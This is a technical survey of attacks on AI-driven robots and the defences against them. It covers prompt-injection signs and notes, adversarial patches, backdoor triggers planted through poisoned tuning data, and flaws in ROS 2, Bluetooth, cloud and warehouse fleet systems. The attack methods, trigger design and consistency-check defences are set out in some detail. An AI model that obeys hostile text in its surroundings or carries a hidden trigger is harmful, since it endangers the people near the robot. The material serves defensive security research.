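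| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | May ignore useful signs |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | One more model call per plan |
| Covering text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Cannot read any labels |

Covering the text stopped every attack without harming ordinary sorting, but that task required no reading. This defense might work for a warehouse robot that gets its routes from a fleet manager, but not for a hospital robot that has to read medicine labels. The warning adds almost no overhead, but when the command included the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

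A robot could be allowed to read everything but accept orders only from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues accept that this works where the operator knows in advance who may give orders, as in a household, but argue that it fails in open places. A self-driving car has to respond to a road worker holding up a sign, and it can't check the worker's credentials. They conclude that an agent has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given its surroundings and its job. That is surely the right aim, but it's much harder to build or test than a text filter.

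### Images that the model misreads

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that contains no message. To make one, an attacker pastes a pattern into many images, measures how far it changes the model's output, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, give the quantity that one such method maximises:

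L = E‖a − a_adv‖²

Here a is the correct movement, a_adv is the movement the model produces with the patch in view, and E is the average over images from many tasks.

A patch contains no instructions, so the remedy is more robust vision, as it is for the pattern on the hospital wall. But better vision can make a model more vulnerable to signs with written instructions. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better ability to read text.

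In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest how a patch affects a vision-language-action model. The model has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Earlier researchers had noticed that patches designed only to cause large errors came to look like robot joints. Fu and colleagues built on this by designing a patch that imitates an arm and weakens the model's internal signal for the real one. The model then plans as though the arm were where the patch is. Even an ordinary picture of an arm worked better than several more sophisticated attacks.

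In simulation, patches can make a model fail almost every task. Wang and colleagues at the University of Arizona used seven published methods to design patches on one group of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, then tested the patches on three other groups. OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model, completed at most 10% of the tasks in any group under any of the attacks, and usually completed none.

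An attacker doesn't always need the model's weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards a movement of the attacker's choice. In one version, the attacker can only send images and instructions to the model and observe the movements it returns. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also works without access to the model's internal calculations, but uses specially designed objects in place of flat patches. When one is in the scene, the robot fails to grasp its target. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes these attacks harder without ruling them out. (False lidar and satellite signals also corrupt perception, but they mainly concern vehicles.)

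Patches seem less effective against models that reason in words. Burbano and colleagues tried patches on LLaVA, a public model, in the landing test. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps the model recover. They tested only one model on one task, but the result fits the others. If an agent has both a planner and a vision-language-action model, the planner may be more exposed to signs and the vision-language-action model to patches, so testing one wouldn't show whether the other is secure.

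Wang and colleagues' defence uses the fact that a patch can't change what the robot's joint sensors report. From the joint angles, a 3D model of the arm and the camera's position, software calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the model's visual features to find where the model has located the arm, and measures the disagreement:

D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

For each small region k of the image, πₖ is the share of the arm-like signal found there, and dₖ is the distance to the nearest region where the arm should be. When D is too large, the software raises an alarm and hides the regions that contribute most to the disagreement.

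Wang and colleagues report that this detected patches accurately and significantly improved task success under attack in simulation, and also worked on a real WidowX arm. When they designed patches to keep D small, those patches lost much of their effect on the robot. The method requires no retraining, but it needs an accurately measured camera position and a reference for what the arm looks like to the model. An engineer who installs the model in a different body, or even moves the camera, would have to redo both. The method also wouldn't detect a hostile sign, because a sign doesn't alter where the model sees the arm.

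### Triggers hidden in training

A hidden trigger, often called a backdoor, is a word, phrase or object that an attacker has taught the model to associate with harmful behaviour. The attacker must influence the training, and someone must then present the trigger while the robot is in use.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) studies a common arrangement in which many robots share a large language model on a server. Each robot has a "soft prompt", a small set of tuned numbers that adapts the shared model to its job. The attacker supplies some of the tuning data or has access to the tuning process, but can't tamper with the robot or the shared model. In most of the experiments, the Binghamton University team poisoned 10% of the tuning data by pairing invented trigger words with harmful plans.

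The tests covered seven language models, with two triggers each. With a trigger present, the models produced the full harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, they behaved properly in at least 99.4% of cases. In a simulated household, the poisoned planners completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones, so a buyer would probably find nothing wrong in an acceptance test.

Carelessly chosen triggers are easier to discover. When the team used ten triggers like those in earlier research, harmless words in the same position also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The team's own selection method reduced this to 2.5%.

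*TrapVLA* (2026) describes triggers that would get past a filter for strange words, which might catch an invented trigger. A language model generates ordinary-sounding opening phrases, and the attacker keeps the most natural ones and pairs them with recordings of failed movements. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) shows how poisoned recordings could enter an open robotics project. The attacker adds a small number of them to the training data for smolVLA, an open robot model. In each one, the attacker starts the command with a trigger word and replaces every movement with the same fixed joint position.

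Defences against these attacks are the least developed of the four. Al Nahian and colleagues leave them to future work, and argue that existing scanners are poorly suited to the problem because they look for one strong link between a trigger and a result. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a model since its supplier signed it, but it can't reveal a trigger that was already there. Inspecting the large shared model would also miss a trigger stored in the soft prompt. The buyer would need to know where the tuning data came from for both the model and every small file added to it. A separate check of each plan might detect that cutting a hand is unrelated to serving an apple, but the *MuTRAP* experiments didn't include one.

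### Whether an attack works on another model or body

Researchers use the word "transfer" for several different results. Burbano and colleagues' signs transferred to new images, but the team designed and tested them separately for each model, so the experiment doesn't show that a sign made for GPT-4o would fool InternVL. Wang and colleagues' patches transferred to new tasks. In their scenario, a company adapts a public model to its own work, and an attacker with the public version can prepare a patch without seeing the company's data or final weights.

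Samarakoon and colleagues' notes allow a cleaner comparison between models because people wrote them without tuning them to any of the three. Averaged across the models, a note disguised as an operator's override succeeded 80% of the time, and one forbidding the correct basket succeeded 67% of the time. The success of other notes depended far more on the model. One telling the robot to move a carrot instead never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen, but it worked every time on Gemini with two of the commands. Switching models can therefore remove one weakness and introduce another.

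Adversarial patches have traditionally transferred badly between models because each model represents movements in its own way. Targeting the image of the robot's arm avoids this problem. Fu and colleagues designed such a patch on one model and tested it on 12 others, where it caused an average failure rate of 63.7%, compared with roughly 18% to 21% for earlier methods. This result comes from simulation, but it is strong evidence that keeping the final model private offers limited protection.

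There is much less evidence on whether these attacks work across different robot bodies. An average over 12 models doesn't separate the effect of a new body from the effect of a new model. A patch that imitates one arm would presumably work less well on a robot that looks quite different, and smolVLA's fixed joint position would put another arm in a different posture or be impossible for it to reach. Attacks on the planner depend less on the body, since "pick up the knife" is the same plan for any robot with hands, although the new robot still needs the skill to do it and a knife in the room.

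These tests also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind those available to robot makers in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

### The demonstrations of 2026

The demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August did use newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that a team called BT6 connected a Unitree Go2 robot dog to Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The team influenced the robot only through its ordinary camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby made it behave more aggressively, and a QR code made it look for a person in black shoes, run up and jump. A QR code is a particularly awkward kind of sign because people nearby can't read it.

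BT6 also found that the Go2's own software includes a skill whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A hostile instruction is more dangerous on a machine that has such functions, so anyone moving a planner to a new robot should review the skills the planner can call there.

At CYBERSEC 2026 in Taiwan, VicOne, which sells robot security, showed a robot dog that made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and took up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a researcher then covered the woman's picture with a leaflet that had bold text about combat readiness, and the dog threw a punch. VicOne had trained the model itself.

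The third demonstration was *MuTRAP*, which researchers presented at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*. They asked a UR5e arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple, adding a trigger word to the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand.

Staged demonstrations like these three can show that an attack is possible on a particular machine and that the whole chain from input to movement works. This is useful because many of the published percentages come from photographs or simulators. The demonstrations can't show how often an attack would succeed, and none of them came with a published count of physical trials.

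A demonstration can also leave the cause uncertain. VicOne's leaflet both added words and covered part of the picture. A trial with a harmless leaflet would have separated the two effects, but iThome doesn't describe one. Samarakoon and colleagues did run this kind of check, using a harmless note. BT6 at least compared the dog's behaviour before, during and after the spoken phrases. The near-100% success rates in *MuTRAP* are for the language models' written plans, and the test with the arm shows only that a real robot can carry one out.

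Besides making a robot move, a successful injection can give the attacker control of its computer. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the hacker conference 39C3, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using prompt injection on the AI agent built into Unitree's robots to run their own code with full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights no longer needs to manipulate the model.

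## Attacks through robot software, radio links and cloud accounts

An attacker can often get full control of a robot's computer without involving the AI model. The model depends on middleware to carry its commands, on a radio link that staff use to set up the robot, and usually on an account with the manufacturer's cloud service. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found robot dogs, humanoids, lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners in which at least one of these three channels accepted unauthorized commands.

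### How a robot's programs find one another

A robot that uses ROS 2 runs many small programs called nodes. One reads the camera, another plans a path and another drives the wheels. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives the messages published there. The wheel driver, for example, subscribes to a topic for speed commands and carries out any command published there.

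ROS 2 usually leaves message delivery to DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industrial messaging standard that needs no central directory. When a node starts, DDS announces it to the other machines on the local network. The machines that respond exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to. If a topic's name, data type and delivery settings match, DDS begins delivering messages. An engineer can therefore plug in a new sensor without configuring the other programs with its address.

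By default, DDS doesn't check who is taking part. Someone with a laptop on the same network can list the topics, watch the camera and publish speed commands, which the wheel driver will execute just as it does the path planner's. The laptop must use the same domain number as the robot, a setting that keeps groups of robots apart, but that number isn't secret.

The original ROS was just as open. MiR's robots, for example, had unprotected ROS interfaces. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271*, an attacker who combined these with a second flaw could take over the whole robot over Wi-Fi.

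An open DDS network may be tolerable in a warehouse where only the robots and their fleet manager can join. If the robot moves to a hospital and joins a network shared with office computers, any infected computer there could drive it. Dividing the hospital network into separate segments helps, because DDS announcements don't normally cross from one segment to another. (Messages between the fleet manager and the robots often use a different standard, such as VDA 5050, which needs its own protection.)

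### What SROS2 adds and what it costs

DDS has an optional security standard, and SROS2 is a set of tools for using it with ROS 2. An engineer creates a certificate authority for the robot or site, and the authority issues keys and certificates to the nodes. Nodes must then prove their identity before exchanging messages. A signed permissions file lists the topics each node may read or publish, so an attacker who takes over the camera node can't use its key to send speed commands. DDS can also encrypt messages and detect changes to them.

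ROS 2 leaves these protections off by default. It also has a permissive mode, in which a node without valid keys still starts, but without protection. This mode is convenient during setup, but engineers can easily forget to turn it off before the robot goes into service.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Deng and others that found vulnerabilities in SROS2's architecture. It also cites 2025 work in which Sakib and others used a supply-chain attack to copy the store of keys and compromise the control of an autonomous vehicle. Encryption doesn't stop an attacker with copied keys, because the attacker looks like a legitimate node.

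Nodes do the identity check when they first connect, which lengthens start-up. Encryption then adds delay and computing work to every message, and more to larger ones, so a stream of camera images takes far more computing than a stream of speed commands. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) treats the effect on ROS 2 communications as something to benchmark alongside the robot's other computing. The delay measured on one robot is a poor guide to the delay on another with a different processor, DDS product or camera, so a team needs to measure it on its own robot under full load.

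Engineers can reduce the overhead by choosing the protection for each topic separately. A warehouse might protect speed commands from tampering and leave floor video unencrypted, but a hospital could hardly leave video of patients unencrypted. Mayoral-Vilches also describes sending ROS 2 traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel between machines. This keeps outsiders from reaching the topics, but it doesn't limit what a compromised program on the VPN can publish.

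### The Go2 and its programming feature

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) shows what an unprotected topic can lead to. Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought a Unitree Go2 robot dog in October 2025 and found the first flaw two days after it arrived.

The Go2 lets owners program sequences of actions. In firmware version 1.1.7, this feature accepted programs from DDS topics without authentication. An attacker who could reach those topics could make the robot run their own program with full administrator rights. The attacker could also link the program to a button on the handheld controller, so that it would run again whenever someone pressed the button.

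Unitree asked the researchers to repeat the attack on version 1.1.11. The attack failed because that version no longer exposed the topics. But Unitree had not repaired the faulty code, and the researchers reached it the same day by altering the programs stored in the owner's phone app.

An attacker needs access to the robot's network to exploit the first flaw, CVE-2026-27509, and a way to change data on the phone to exploit the second, CVE-2026-27510. Unitree told Laflamme that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, contained patches. Unitree also tightened its checks on programs that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the EDU version because of that product's purpose, as its buyers presumably want direct access to the topics. A hospital that borrowed an EDU robot from a university could therefore be exposed to the flaw.

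Unitree staff reproduced both attacks, which makes the evidence stronger than a single demonstration. Laflamme confirmed the flaws on a few firmware versions and says older versions and other Unitree products may also be affected.

### The G1 and its setup link

A robot without a screen or keyboard usually gets its Wi-Fi password from the owner's phone over Bluetooth. The robot has no network connection at that point and may not have an owner on record, so it can't easily tell whose phone to trust.

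In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a Bluetooth attack that exploited a setup flaw shared by two Unitree robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The attack gave complete access to the robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers said an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range.

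In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how one of them, CVE-2026-76640, combined with an error in Unitree's cloud service:

- The robot accepted the first setup message from any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. The later steps still required a secret key belonging to that robot.
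- Unitree's cloud service supplied the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot.
- With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup code. A memory error there gave full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-76639, gave an attacker on a nearby network control of the same computer without using Bluetooth.

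Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. This stopped strangers from using the attack and required no change to the robots. An attacker now needs the robot's key or an account already linked to the robot. A previous user may have both, so the attack is still a risk when a robot passes to a new user.

The safety of the robot's own software is less certain. The Hacker News could not confirm in August that a repaired firmware version existed. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme hasn't checked it.

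Laflamme calls the attack "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could infect the next. His test with two G1 robots in one room shows that the attack can pass between robots, but the test can't show how far the attack would spread through a fleet with mixed firmware, or between robots that are rarely close together.

Radio links can be insecure after setup too. Modern Robotics & A.I. also covers an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, on the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. According to the advisory, which listed no fix, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without logging in.

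### Shark's certificates

Each Shark robot vacuum used a certificate to connect to a message server on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The server checked that the certificate was valid, but SharkNinja, the manufacturer, hadn't restricted it to messages for that one vacuum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, someone who extracted a certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same AWS region. The receiving vacuums ran those commands with full administrator rights, which on some models exposed the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

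The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, took control only of vacuums he had bought himself. He also watched one AWS region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 serial numbers, 673,816 of them from machines that sent a reply associated with the command feature. The second figure is a reasonable estimate of how many machines had the feature, not how many were hacked. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

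SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the flaw. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the patch to 20 July and quotes a penetration tester who calls the flaw a failure of authorisation (checking what a user may do) rather than authentication (checking who the user is). Unitree's cloud service had the same kind of flaw, because it accepted a genuine account without checking which robot the account owned.

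A site's firewall gives little protection against this kind of flaw. Most firewalls block connections from outside, but the robot itself opens the connection to the cloud, and the attacker's commands come back through it. The robot is also vulnerable at every site where it uses the same cloud service. A hospital with a carefully managed network could be exposed because someone elsewhere took apart a second-hand robot of the same make.

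### Counting the known flaws

A free public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software opened on 2 December 2026. The group behind it, the Robotic Hacking Community, has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives figures from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 | 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | 79.1% |
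| Attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 | 255 robot records | 31.8% |

The first row covers a much larger and more varied group than the others, so its percentage isn't comparable with theirs. Only eight of the 237 assessed records outside the 897 require someone to touch the machine. Most of the rest presumably require a program or account already on it.

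The number of robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix is a minimum, because some of the other 128 may have fixes that nobody documented. Still, 90% of AI software records have such evidence, and the gap is large enough to suggest that robot makers repair fewer flaws, or at least publish less about their repairs. The safety figure is the group's own judgement.

The database records each flaw once, whether it affects a rare research arm or a million vacuum cleaners, and popular, affordable robots probably get more attention from researchers. VicOne, the robot security company behind the leaflet demonstration, helped build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. None of this makes the counts wrong, but a hospital can't read 65.5% as the chance that its own robot is open to attack.

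### AI agents that look for flaws

The number of records may soon grow quickly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent called CAI access to three consumer robots and told it only the product names. The agent looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where possible, developed working attacks. A person supervised and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

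| Robot | Flaws found | A serious example |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Login details shared by the whole fleet, which gave access to 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | A Bluetooth link with no login, on an interface that includes motor commands |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Bluetooth commands with no login, which might turn off the suction while the robot is on a window |

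The work took about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. These figures don't support the paper's claim that finding the 38 flaws would previously have taken months, and they weren't measured under controlled conditions. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were found by reading code, and the researchers didn't confirm them with a working attack.

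The researchers also have commercial interests. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and a co-author works for IOActive, which sells robot security tests. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) rates 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high, based on the team's own severity scores.

IOActive also compares the results with its own 2017 tests of more than a dozen robots, which found open network services, unencrypted messages and unsigned software updates. The same kinds of flaw were present nine years later. The agent therefore succeeded in large part because these products had so little basic security. Testing it on a robot whose maker had already fixed the obvious mistakes would be more informative.

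Missing ownership checks, like Unitree's, are harder for traditional automated tools to detect because they don't cause crashes. AI models are getting better at finding such logic errors. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 historical bugs without hints in a December 2026 test. They also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the kind of security chip that attestation relies on.

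People sometimes find security flaws by accident. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes an engineer who wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller. He used the coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's cloud, and discovered that the access token for his vacuum also worked for about 7,000 others in more than 20 countries.

Robots are part of a wider rise in reported software flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. Defenders can use the same agents. For example, a hospital could have one examine a robot before letting it onto the network. But finding a flaw is only useful if someone repairs it, and Hypershell told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability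 disclosure reports".

### Where the main weakness lies

Researchers disagree about whether the main weak point is the model, the system around it or the coupling between model, control and body.

Some of the best evidence that the AI model itself can be a weak point comes from RoboHarm, a test that Robocurve published in September 2026. Researchers asked three AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks with real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. The robots did not necessarily complete the harmful task in the other trials. The researchers did not have to steal a key or find a software flaw, so better passwords would not have helped, and they would not stop a robot from obeying a hostile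 sign either. Popular AI concludes that the machine needs physical limits outside the model.

In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for examining the system around the AI model as well as the model itself. They examined the Go2's radio links, phone app, cloud service and hardware, and found ten flaws that they call the "Ten Sins". Only one concerned the AI model, which refused inappropriate requests in English but accepted equivalent ones in Chinese. The other nine included an encryption key shared by every Go2, a phone app that accepted any server's certificate, and a USB connection through which someone could replace the robot's software.

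Two of the nine flaws are particularly bad for a robot that moves between sites. The Go2 had a remote login with a standard factory password, reachable from every Wi-Fi network the robot joined. Unitree's cloud also assigned an unclaimed robot to the first account that sent the right serial number and setup messages. If a company reset the robot before passing it to another site, an attacker could claim it before the new user did.

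The nine-out-of-ten figure partly reflects where the team looked, because most of its methods, such as intercepting radio traffic and taking apart the app, can only find flaws outside the model. What the flaws allow an attacker to do is stronger evidence. A hostile sign works some of the time, depending on the model and the wording, while an attacker with the factory password gets in every time and can then replace the model.

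Ma and colleagues argue that many failures come from the coupling between parts, even when no single part is broken. A plan can be correct in words and still ignore force, friction or timing. The vision software may be unsure where an object is, but it rarely passes that uncertainty to the planner, so the robot moves at full speed when it should slow down and look again. Several steps that are each safe can also add up to a dangerous result. This argument explains accidents that a better password or a more obedient model would not prevent. But it comes from a survey that doesn't count how often coupling causes harm compared with the other two causes, and much of it concerns failures that don't need an attacker.

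These positions are closer than they look, and four researchers at Shandong University co-wrote both *Beyond Model Jailbreak* and the survey by Ma and colleagues. They differ partly because they address different questions. The surrounding system is usually the easiest way to take over a robot on sale in 2026, and the Unitree and Shark cases strongly support this. As manufacturers repair those flaws, the model will account for more of the remaining risk. The coupling matters most when the aim is to prevent injury, whatever the cause.

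## Warehouses

A mobile robot in a warehouse can do little useful work until other machines assign it a job, open doors and clear an aisle. An attacker who controls one of those machines may not need to compromise the robot itself.

### The equipment a robot works with

The warehouse management system (WMS) records what stock the site holds, where it is and which orders must ship. Workers update it with barcode scanners and handheld terminals, and it sends labels to wireless printers. When goods need moving, the WMS sends a request to the fleet manager, which also operates doors and lifts and sends robots to their chargers. The fleet manager's messages usually travel over the site's Wi-Fi through a message broker, a server that forwards each message to the machines subscribed to it.

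Many sites use robots from several makers. If each maker's robots had their own fleet manager, two managers could easily send robots into the same aisle. VDA 5050, which is voluntary, is a common message format that lets one fleet manager control all the robots. Two German industry associations, VDA for cars and VDMA for machinery, developed it. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (March 2026) sets out version 3.0.0.

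### One order, from request to delivery

VDA 5050 messages travel over MQTT, a lightweight protocol. Like DDS, MQTT uses named topics, but it sends every message through the broker. Suppose the WMS requests that a pallet be taken to a loading dock, and the fleet manager chooses a robot with serial number 0001, made by a company called KIT.

1. The fleet manager writes the route as a list of nodes (places) and edges (the paths between them). It numbers them in the order of travel, so the first node is 0, the first edge is 1 and the second node is 2.
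2. It publishes the order to the topic vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order, and the broker forwards it to the robot.
3. If the whole path is free, one order message is enough. Otherwise, the fleet manager releases the route in pieces, and the robot waits at the last released node until the next piece arrives.
4. The robot publishes its progress on its "state" topic whenever something changes, and at least every 30 seconds.
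5. When the robot reports that it has delivered the pallet, the fleet manager can close the job in the WMS.

These messages are tiny. An order with three nodes and two edges takes 206 + (3 × 154) + (2 × 434) = 1,536 bytes, based on the estimates in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* by Wagner, Toenning and colleagues. But the paper also notes that a delay of around 50 milliseconds can make a robot brake. An attacker could therefore slow a whole site just by congesting its Wi-Fi.

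Under the format, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released node, so switching off the Wi-Fi doesn't stop the fleet at once. The fleet manager stores which robots may use which paths but leaves those restrictions out of its orders, so a robot that receives a forged order may be unable to detect that the path is forbidden. The safety controller should still stop it from hitting anyone.

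### What VDA 5050 leaves to the operator

Version 3.0.0 specifies no security measures. Its scope excludes secure communication and data protection, and one sentence on MQTT leaves protocol security to the broker's configuration. It also isn't a safety standard, and it doesn't cover links to doors and lifts or divide responsibilities between the operator, installer and suppliers.

This is reasonable because sites differ, cloud brokers impose their own topic names, and advice on encryption goes out of date faster than a message format. But a buyer can't learn anything about a product's security from "VDA 5050 compatible" on its data sheet. Someone at the site has to decide whether to encrypt the traffic, how each robot proves its identity, what each robot may send and receive, and who replaces the keys. The installer and the operator could each reasonably assume that the other has done this.

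### Permissions for one robot

The suggested topic names contain the robot's serial number, so an operator can easily write separate permissions for each robot. The table lists the permissions for robot 0001. It also compares what a thief could do with the robot's credential if the broker enforced these permissions with what the thief could do if the broker let any logged-in machine use every topic.

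| Topic | Robot 0001 may | Stolen credential, permissions enforced | Stolen credential, no permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | Receive its own | See where 0001 is going | Send any robot along a route of the thief's choice |
| instantActions | Receive its own | See immediate commands to 0001 | Cancel every robot's work |
| zoneSet | Receive its own | See the zones for 0001 | Change the zones for any robot that uses them |
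| responses | Receive its own | See replies to 0001 | Approve another robot's request to enter a controlled zone |
| state | Send its own | Report a false position or delivery for 0001 | Do so for the whole fleet |
| visualization | Send its own | Show 0001 in the wrong place on a monitoring screen | Show every robot in the wrong place |
| connection | Send its own | Make 0001 appear offline | Make the fleet appear offline |
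| factsheet | Send its own | Misstate the size of 0001 | Misstate the size of any robot |

Permissions limit the damage to roughly one robot instead of the whole fleet, but they don't eliminate it. A false position from robot 0001 could still lead the fleet manager to release an aisle that 0001 is blocking. Permissions also don't protect against a stolen fleet manager credential, because the fleet manager has to be able to send orders to every robot.

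A failure of MQTT access control in DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners exposed live cameras and microphones, according to the Sessionize biography *Sammy Azdoufal*. A warehouse MQTT broker without access limits has the same weakness.

A site may add functions that the table doesn't cover. Wagner and colleagues propose an extension that lets a remote worker drive a stuck robot, with commands arriving 20 times a second. The worker's software needs permission to steer robots directly, so its credential would be more useful to a thief than a robot's. The operator could grant the permission for one robot at a time and withdraw it when the robot is no longer stuck.

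### The Brightpick flaws

Broker permissions don't help if a stranger can use the fleet manager's own controls. Brightpick, a Slovak company, makes warehouse robots and the Mission Control software that manages them. On 13 November 2025, CISA published three flaws that Souvik Kandar had reported. CISA's *Brightpick Mission Control / Internal Logic Control* (2025) lists them with these severity scores:

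- CVE-2025-64307 (6.5): a control page had no login. Anyone who could reach it could start or halt robots, assign jobs, clear stations and deploy storage totes.
- CVE-2025-64308 (7.5): the web application's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a fixed username and password or similar credentials.
- CVE-2025-64309 (8.6): a web address gave out device data, settings and credentials without a login.

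The flaw that let a stranger control the robots has the lowest score, so a warehouse that repairs flaws in order of published score would have left it until last. CISA rated its effect on integrity as high but its effect on availability as none, although halting robots is an attack on availability. Rating availability as high too would raise the score to 8.1.

CISA's *Brightpick Mission Control / Internal Logic Control Unprotected Transport of Credentials* (2025), revised in June 2026, explains that the fixed credentials were for Brightpick's documentation portal and lowers the flaw's severity score to 6.5.

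CISA's *Brightpick Mission Control / Internal Logic Control Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2025) originally stated that Brightpick had not responded to CISA. The revised version reports that Brightpick had fixed the flaws by 4 February 2026 in version 1.67.0 and added a login layer to every installation in use. CISA did not revise the advisory until 25 June, more than four months later, so an operator who relied on it in the meantime would have thought there was no fix.

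The new login layer sits between a "public load balancer" and the internal service. This suggests that people outside the warehouse could reach some of these pages, but CISA scored the control-page flaw on the assumption that an attacker would be on a nearby network. An operator should ask Brightpick which applied to its site, and check the old access logs. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaws when it published the advisory. NVD may never publish its own assessment of the control-page flaw, because it isn't prioritising it for further analysis.

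### Scanners, printers and the WMS

An attacker can also start with equipment not usually considered part of the robot system. *Hacking warehouses by all means necessary* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by Sergey Sidorov and Haidar Kabibo on attacks against barcode scanners, handheld terminals, wireless printers, robots and automated sorting systems. The speakers consider the warehouse management system (WMS) the critical component because an attack on it can block the whole warehouse.

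The security company Kaspersky published very similar findings in October 2026, probably from the same research. Gibson (2026) reports in *Barcode scanners in cybersecurity threat to warehouse industry* that the company's experts found a way in through a widely used barcode scanner during an audit of a warehouse. CNews' *Найден новый способ атаки на российские онлайн-магазины и склады* (2026) reports that flaws in wireless scanners could let attackers access warehouse computers and disrupt the processing and shipping of orders.

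Many wireless scanners connect to a computer as keyboards, so the computer treats whatever they send as typing. An attacker who impersonated such a scanner could type commands instead of product numbers. From that computer, the attacker might reach the WMS and create transport requests. The fleet manager would turn these into genuine orders, and the broker's permissions would let them through. The fleet manager therefore needs its own checks, such as refusing to send goods to a closed dock or to move far more pallets than the day's sales require.

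Kaspersky's research is good evidence that attackers can get into a warehouse's systems through a scanner, but it doesn't show how many warehouses have the weakness. Kaspersky also sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such weaknesses. Even so, replacing or isolating a scanner costs little compared with losing the warehouse management system (WMS).

### Who might attack, and how

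A warehouse can keep strangers out, so most attackers either come through the network or already have a reason to be inside. The entries below are judgements for a typical site.

| Attacker | Starting access | Likely attack | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Site pass, maintenance laptop, temporary account | An infected laptop joins the robots' network, often without the contractor knowing | Stopped robots, copied floor map |
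| Network intruder | An office computer, scanner or Wi-Fi password | Moves on to the WMS or fleet manager | False orders, stolen goods |
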